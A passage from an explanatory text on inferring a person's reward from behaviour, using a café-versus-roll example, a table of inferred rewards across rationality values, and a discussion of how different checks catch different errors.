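| 2 (true) | 0.50 | 3.00 | Café | 21 streets |
| 3 | 0.66 | 2.02 | Café | 13 streets |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.23 | Café | 4 streets |

The inferred reward varies more than fourfold, but the helper orders from the café in every case, so it can follow that recommendation on mornings at home without knowing $\beta$ accurately. It should not send her to a café 15 streets away until it has a better estimate.

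None of these checks compares the inferred reward with the person's real reward, because nobody has a record of the real one, and even the person's own account may be biased. This is why Chan and colleagues simulated their demonstrators.

The checks can still catch different mistakes, because predictions test the reward and planner together, known rewards test the planner, and questions test the reward. A mistake that affects all three checks is harder to find. For example, if the walker has always believed that she ought to enjoy a proper breakfast, she may choose the café when it is close and praise it in the evening, even though she would have been happier with the roll.
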